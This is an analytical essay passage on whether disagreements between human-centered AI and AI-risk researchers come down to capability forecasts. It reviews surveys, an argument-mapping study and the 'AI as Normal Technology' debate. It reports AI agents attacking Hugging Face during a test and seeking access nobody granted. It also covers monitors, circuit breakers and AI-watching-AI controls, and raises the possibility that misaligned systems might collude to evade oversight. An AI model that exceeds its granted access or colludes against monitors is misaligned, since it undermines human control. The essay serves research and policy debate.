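The experts predicted that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. Both dates were too late, though the experts were closer. The superforecasters were also less worried about AI, so these results fit the idea that people worry less about AI when they underestimate it.

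If capability forecasts were the main driver, one might expect the most accurate forecasters to be the most worried. FRI found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it seems, because the accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The experts did better on AI, for example, but were further off on the price of green hydrogen. Someone could have predicted AI very well and still have a mediocre overall score. A proper test would compare accuracy on AI questions alone with views of AI risk.

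These scores come from the 2022 tournament, not the 2023 collaboration, although the skeptics in the collaboration had also taken part in the tournament. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030. Researchers can then check whether people who were wrong about AI capabilities change their views of the risk or find a new reason to keep them.

### Experts who expect tools

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs, named "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, experts who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to think that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that others overstate catastrophic risks. In the second, experts who agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think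 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

This looks like the division between human-centered AI and risk research, centered on a forecast. The table gives average answers to six of the survey's nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
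|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

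Safety researchers had higher expectations of AI than academics did. They were more inclined, by over a point, to think that AGI was close enough to worry about and that existing methods could produce it. But the two groups disagreed even more about the off switch, a question of control, and were surprisingly close on self-preservation. Correlations can't show whether the capability forecasts produced the other beliefs, or whether people who were already worried found rapid progress more plausible.

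The sample is also a poor basis for comparing groups. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates a 10% response rate, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The published percentages imply that eight of the 86 people who gave their occupation were safety researchers, but the averages in the table imply seven. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey. If one person in a group of seven changed an answer from 1 to 5, the average would rise by 0.57, more than the gap between safety researchers and academics on whether AIs will be tools.

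One result from the whole sample is harder to explain with forecasts. About 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% thought researchers should be concerned about these risks even though they considered AGI too far away to worry about. They may have been thinking of misuse or other dangers that don't require AGI.

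Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who find these arguments persuasive are also more likely to read about them. The FRI skeptics are a better test, and their forecasts changed little after they learned the arguments. Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell, and found at most small changes, though reading for less than five minutes is a weak test.

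The tool cluster isn't a simple proxy for HCAI, because its members generally wanted AGI sooner. Participants who wanted AGI soon leaned toward trusting the off switch (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it distrusted the switch (1.8). Shneiderman's preference for tools is a design choice, whereas survey participants gave a forecast. An HCAI designer could doubt that the off switch will work and insist on a reliable one for that reason.

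### Where podcast guests part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) broke arguments into their premises to see where opponents contradict each other. The arguments came from 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many guests from AI.

Two language models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and premises from the transcripts, and a third combined their work. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, including arguments by people who had never debated each other. For existential risk, this produced 7,526 pairs with conflicting conclusions. In each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, which are those that settling another disagreement wouldn't resolve.

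The table compares the roots with the premises that speakers used. Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type | Example of a disagreement | Share of roots | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can many good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up? | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Does the history of countermeasures apply to unrecoverable harm? | 19.0% | 38.6% |
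| Evaluative | Is an outcome desirable? | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The first three examples come from comparing Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

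A strict reading of premise 4 therefore has limited support. Forecasts caused only about a quarter of the root disagreements, and not all forecasts concern capability. If causal beliefs also counted as forecasts, the fraction would rise to about two-thirds, but the shared beliefs would then have to include many about how AI behaves and how people could stop it.

The distinction between forecasts and causal premises is also rather unclear. LeCun predicts that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as the AI systems trying to manipulate them, which the study classes as a forecast. He also expects these assistants to block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. This is a claim about the future too, but the study classes it as causal. The website of the business school INSEAD describes an earlier version of *Why They Disagree*, which sorted premises into definitional,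 factual, causal and moral ones, with no separate type for forecasts. The 25.7% depends partly on how the researchers separated the two types.

These percentages also don't measure how much disagreement would vanish if people shared a forecast, because each root disagreement counts once, however many others depend on it. In the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, four other disagreements would disappear if the two agreed on how gradually AI will improve, so this forecast matters more than its single entry suggests. One of the most common optimistic arguments was also about capability, with ten speakers seeing no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

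Values account for a small share of the disagreements, which is some evidence against the idea that optimists and pessimists simply want different things. But speakers rarely state values they take for granted, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Two human reviewers checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but the percentages also depend on how models later classified the disagreements. The arguments podcast guests make in public may also differ from the ones that persuaded them.

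The study is hard to apply to the gap between HCAI and risk research because it compares people who disagree about the same topic, while the two fields often disagree about which topic deserves attention. For example, a researcher who studies how chatbots affect lonely people and one who studies loss of control over AI could accept all of each other's findings and still compete for the same grant.

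The types of disagreement also vary by topic. For jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots of disagreement, so better predictions might help a great deal. For AI's effects on human relationships, they made up only 10.7%, and values and definitions seemed to matter more than for other topics, although Koçak and colleagues had too few arguments to be confident of this. In one comparison, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that it can, but thinks human company is better. A more accurate forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't settle whether he is right.

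### Asking the two fields directly

None of these three studies samples HCAI researchers as a group. Field mainly contacted machine-learning researchers, and the podcast guests were people Fridman invited. Some of these people may work on HCAI, but the results don't separate them from the others.

FRI also measured estimates of risk, while premise 4 is about priorities, and people who disagree about the risk can still share priorities. One of the skeptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". This person had a very different forecast from the concerned group but might have supported much of the same work.

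A more direct test would be to have researchers in both fields divide 100 hours of work among several projects, then do it again assuming the other field's forecasts. Suppose an HCAI researcher gives 5 hours to loss of control and a risk researcher gives it 70. If the HCAI researcher would give it 60 hours under the risk researcher's forecasts, adopting those forecasts would close about 85% of the gap. If she would give it only 15 hours, adopting them would close about 15%. The experiment should first swap only forecasts of what AI will be able to do, then add forecasts of whether people can control it. Otherwise, a large change caused by forecasts about control could be mistaken for an effect of forecasts about capability.

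## What would still be disputed if forecasts were shared

Until someone asks researchers in both fields how shared forecasts would change their work, two extreme cases can give some idea. In case A, everyone in both fields is certain that AI will never get better than it was in 2026. In case B, everyone is certain that there will be generally superhuman agents by 2030. If premise 4 is right, the two fields should have mostly the same priorities as each other in each case.

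| Line of work | Case A: AI stops at its 2026 level | Case B: generally superhuman agents by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| HCAI: testing products with their users | Continues, and gets easier | Continues, but results go out of date quickly |
| HCAI: helping people supervise agents | Continues | Becomes urgent |
| HCAI: preparing for AGI | Lapses | Becomes urgent |
| Risk: preventing misuse | Continues | Continues, with more at stake |
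| Risk: preventing AI from seizing power | Shrinks to containing known agents | Becomes urgent |
| Risk: preparing for runaway progress | Lapses | Becomes urgent |
| Risk: forecasting capabilities | Lapses | Mostly lapses |
| Risk: slow basic research | Mostly lapses | Mostly lapses |
| Both: preserving people's influence over society | Continues | Becomes urgent |

These entries are judgements about what each kind of work is for. Slow basic research does badly in both cases because it helps only if powerful AI eventually arrives but takes a long time.

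### If AI stopped improving

In Case A, AI's effects would keep changing for years as people, including criminals, found new uses for the same models. HCAI's methods would work better than they do now, because the results of a year-long laboratory trial would still apply to the models people were using. Risk researchers would still work on misuse and on containing agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but they could study those agents for as long as they liked.

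Two groups with very different forecasts already agree on some of what to expect from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect that industries will adopt AI gradually and that people whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks.

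The joint authors also expected that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later lasted for days, so agents at the 2026 level may already be harder to manage than the joint authors expected. Both fields would still want such agents supervised. In case A the gap between the fields would nearly close, mainly because risk researchers would no longer have a separate subject to study.

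### If superhuman agents were certain

Case B would change HCAI more. A usability study that takes three years would be nearly useless for the systems of 2030, though people using today's products would still need help. The field assumes that users can judge a tool's results, but helping them do so would become its main research problem. Risk researchers already work on this problem when they try to use AI to help people oversee AI.

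The two fields might also converge on what people should still decide. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, name two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: people must keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and rival powers must stay stable enough for anyone to build such a world. HCAI has a lot to offer on people's agency but little on rival powers. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who expects superintelligence and warns that people could lose control of it. He shares HCAI's goal of increasing human agency, and wants the industry to build technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

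But knowing how capable AI will become wouldn't settle how dangerous it will be. Jakob Nielsen already has roughly this forecast and expects the machines to be obedient. An HCAI researcher who agreed with him would work on making superhuman agents useful, while a risk researcher would still want to know whether anyone could stop them. Case B would therefore end the disagreement only if the two fields also agreed about control.

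Both cases also leave out the uncertainty most researchers have. Even if they agreed that case B had a 10% chance, they would still have to decide whether that was enough to change their plans.

### Capability without power

The best-known argument that people can control very capable AI comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Neither is known as an HCAI researcher, but they regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they borrow some of their methods from human-computer interaction. They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, so it doesn't fit neatly into premise 3.

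Their argument starts by separating capability from *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Similarly, a program that understood banking better than any banker would have little power over a bank if it could only read last month's accounts.

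Narayanan and Kapoor describe losing control of AI as a two-step process in which AI gains power by becoming more capable, then uses that power against people's interests. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather prevent AI from gaining the power. They think risk researchers rely on aligning whatever systems become powerful because those researchers are too pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining power.

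They also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, and they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where computers far outperform people. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that tests in which people donate a small bonus to charity wouldn't refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often donate voluntarily.

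Kokotajlo's group replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They compare the objection to "intelligence" with an objection to "size". It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. They also see no reason why forecasting skill should be limited to the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but forecasters working in teams with better methods later beat them.

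Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this objection misses their point, because they never said human ability was fixed. They argue that better tools, including AI, improve it, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

That comparison works only if the people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the computer. If running a company turned out to be like chess, a director would have to obey her AI to do as well as it does alone, and she would be in control in name only. So the first step of their argument depends on a capability forecast that most important tasks won't turn out like chess. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, questions how normal even the future they expect would be. If chief executives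 can hand most big decisions to AI, the post argues, the AI must already think much as people do.

### Slow adoption

The next premise is that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each of which takes time. People develop new AI methods, build products with them, decide to use the products, and reorganise to use them well. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factories gained little from it until they changed their layout and how they organised work.

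The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, but the boldest ones will determine the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but their doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The project's scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the obstacles that hospitals do, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

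The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Even if the two sides shared a forecast, they might soon disagree again, because each would interpret the next survey differently.

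Slow adoption protects well against sudden mass unemployment but less well against a dangerous agent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If giving an agent tools and a network to work on counts as deployment, then deployment begins inside the laboratory, long before the slow stages of adoption that are supposed to give society time to adapt.

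### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is that people can control AI without first solving alignment. They think the debate has concentrated on two extremes, leaving safety to the AI or having a person approve every action. Approving everything turns people into rubber stamps, or loses out to competitors who don't bother. Between the extremes, they list many other methods:

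- audits before and during use;
- monitors that call a person when something looks wrong;
- circuit breakers that stop a system at a preset limit;
- access only to the files and tools a task needs;
- actions that people can reverse, an idea from human-computer interaction;
- simple, reliable AI systems that watch over more capable ones.

They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of work, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. They also argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether it is doing harm. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so the better defenses are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They would use the same defenses outside the model against an AI that misbehaved without being directed to. In their guide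 they go further and say that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that they would work against much more capable AI. It compares them to a good password, which stops most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and alignment would provide roughly that loyalty in AI. Using AI to watch AI may not help either, since two misaligned systems could make a deal.

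The joint statement narrowed this dispute considerably. Its authors all agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that other forms of control will help with weaker systems, but they think alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because they expect those other forms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

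### How much of the control dispute is a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint statement that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology. They say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. This looks like good evidence for premise 4, since people on one side say they would give up their framework if the other side's forecast came true.

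It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecast that would change their minds includes the word "deployed". They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory alone. Someone who accepts that strong AGI will arrive by 2030 has therefore also accepted that adoption will be fast and that the usual bottlenecks will be overcome, which is much more than a forecast of what AI can do. In their guide, two months earlier, they had said that a new breakthrough in capability shouldn't make anyone doubt their view.

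The two sides also disagree about what the crux is. Kokotajlo's group thinks it is self-improvement, which they expect to begin within two to ten years and to make the other side's calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree because an AI that improves its own design still can't remove bottlenecks outside itself. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. That concession has become more important since METR estimated that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed.

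Narayanan and Kapoor haven't revised the framework much since. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called threats to humanity's existence a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. He still expected the large effects to take decades. The newer essays he and Kapoor list in *At a glance* include *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August.

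The dispute about control is therefore mostly about forecasts, but only some of these concern capability. Others concern whether institutions will keep power away from capable systems, and whether safeguards that work on today's agents will work on more capable ones. A shared forecast about capability would settle the dispute if AI stopped improving, but would otherwise leave much of it open.

People can also agree on policy while disagreeing about forecasts. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies because both groups want transparency from AI companies, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, rejects their description of AI but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, precisely because AI isn't normal. If opposite forecasts can lead to the same policies, different forecasts can't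 explain every difference in priorities.

### Who answers for an agent

Critics of talk about autonomous AI often object both that such talk hides the people responsible for AI's actions and that it draws attention away from people AI is harming now. The first objection has a long history in HCAI. Shneiderman raised it in his 1997 debates with Maes, and Chirag Shah shares the worry.

Writers outside HCAI now make the same point about recent events. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argues that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, a commentary on technology policy, Sinha (2026) says that such language misdirects public concern. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology leaders benefit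 from the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only they can make it safe.

Suppose an agent that manages a pharmacy's orders cancels a delivery of insulin. The agent cancelled the order, and the pharmacy let a poorly tested agent cancel orders. Both descriptions are true, but an engineer looking for the fault needs the first, while a patient who went without insulin needs to know who let it happen. If a company answers the patient with the engineer's description, it leaves out the pharmacy's decision to use the agent.

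This wouldn't change much if the agent were more capable. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work, even employees much cleverer than they are. Greater autonomy can make it harder to show that anyone was careless, but the law can hold people liable without proof of carelessness, as it often does with keepers of dangerous animals. Whether it should do so for AI is a question about fairness and incentives that would arise in both case A and case B.

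Accountability depends on being able to trace harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. Regulators revoked the license of Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and Cruise fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think its poor safety was a large part of the reason. With social media, researchers still argue about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Four car companies are thin evidence that markets reward safety, but the contrast with social media is useful. Harm from AI agents could be easy or hard to trace, depending on whether anyone outside the company can see the agents' records. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face attack.

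Risk researchers want those records too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a bill in the US Congress that would make developers publish their case that a system is safe, report critical incidents and submit to audits. An incident report could help a lawyer find out who ignored a warning and help a researcher find out whether training had encouraged the behavior. The two fields do disagree about the language of responsibility, but they have little reason to want different things.

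### People harmed now

The objection about present harm is harder to answer because attention and money are limited. Narayanan and Kapoor list harms such as entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and mass surveillance. They argue that if AI is normal technology, these harms become far more important than catastrophic risks, because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. This ranking depends partly on a forecast, so someone certain of case B could accept that every harm on the list is serious and still put loss of control first.

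They also say that AI safety research focuses too heavily on harmful capabilities. The AI Futures Project disputes this and estimates that papers on concerns such as bias outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. It adds that Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI, compared with perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined. The 125 is a rough figure, a quarter of someone else's projection for 2025. Counts of researchers also don't measure what journalists and politicians pay attention to, which is Sinha's main concern.

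Some campaigns now combine the two concerns. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports on a declaration calling for human control of AI and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about catastrophic risk, was advertising a similar message at the same time. The Elders, a group of former leaders, joined AI experts and Nobel laureates in publishing a declaration that describes AI's harms as already visible and calls on governments to regulate companies.

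But work on one concern can hinder work on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favor making powerful models widely available, so that no company dominates and defenders have good tools. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting powerful models to a few companies would have the opposite effects. The AI Futures Project answers that it doesn't propose banning open models while leaving the large companies alone, and would rather regulate those companies first. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a model that anyone can download stays available after someone discovers it is dangerous.

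Researchers who shared a forecast and agreed on a list of effects could still disagree about values, and no forecast about AI could settle that disagreement. Suppose one project would certainly stop an unfair benefits system from ruining 5,000 lives, and another would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the second project would save 8,000 lives on average. A researcher can accept both numbers and still choose the first project, because the harm is certain and an institution is wronging people who could say so themselves. Another can choose the second because it would help more people on average.

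### Acting before a danger is proven

The case for worrying about AI takeover is a chain of arguments, like Carlsmith's six premises, about systems that don't exist yet. Some people want to see the danger before they act to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful version of this view. They define a *speculative risk* as one whose true size might be zero, where more research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled whether it would hit. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, they say, because it mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

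They also don't trust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, because there is neither a record of past cases nor a precise model to base them on. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck.

The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is speculative too, since skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. By the same standard, the claim that AI will erode social trust would also be speculative. It also points to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19, while others thought predicting a pandemic required too many unproven assumptions and lost time they needed by waiting for proof.

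COVID-19 is a convenient example for the group, which partly acknowledges this by mentioning the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. The virus was already killing people in March 2020, so the argument for precaution had fewer steps than Carlsmith's. But the group is right that uncertainty about a danger isn't a reason to act as if there were none.

Whether to wait depends largely on whether a warning will come in time. Let $p$ be the chance that the danger is real, $w$ the chance of a clear and timely warning if it is, $C$ the cost of a precaution that works, and $H$ the harm without it. Acting now costs $C$. The expected cost of waiting is:

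$$p\,[\,wC + (1-w)H\,]$$

Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real and would do a thousand times as much harm as the precaution. If a timely warning is 99% likely, the expected harm from waiting is about half that of acting now. If it is 90% likely, the expected harm from waiting is about five times that of acting now. Two people who agree on the 5% can therefore disagree about whether to act now, because one thinks a timely warning is more likely. This calculation assumes that the precaution would work and would do no more harm if taken later.

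Narayanan and Kapoor do expect warnings. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. OpenAI's agents partly support this view, since they misbehaved in a test. But a warning helps only if someone recognises it, and staff had let an earlier alert pass.

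IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* separates hypothetical warning signs from documented cases, and lists the Hugging Face breach as its first documented case. The breach supports an early step of the theoretical argument, that agents will seek access nobody gave them. It doesn't demonstrate the later steps, in which such agents become too powerful for people to stop, because demonstrating those would require the catastrophe to happen.

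Part of this dispute doesn't depend on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether laws against biased AI would pass the same test. Both are arguing about what governments may do to people who disagree. Case B would make that question more urgent but wouldn't answer it. Even if everyone were certain that superhuman agents were coming in 2030, nobody would yet have seen one try to take power.

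But the principle applies much more to laws than to research. A researcher who studies AI takeover doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so she can reasonably start with weaker evidence than a legislator needs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more funding for research on AI's risks. Some policies can also be justified without settling the dispute. CFG's *AI Preparedness* identifies twenty options for Europe that it rates as working well in all five of its very different scenarios for AI's future. The standard of evidence matters most for measures that would do considerable harm if the danger isn't real, such as stopping the development of more capable models.
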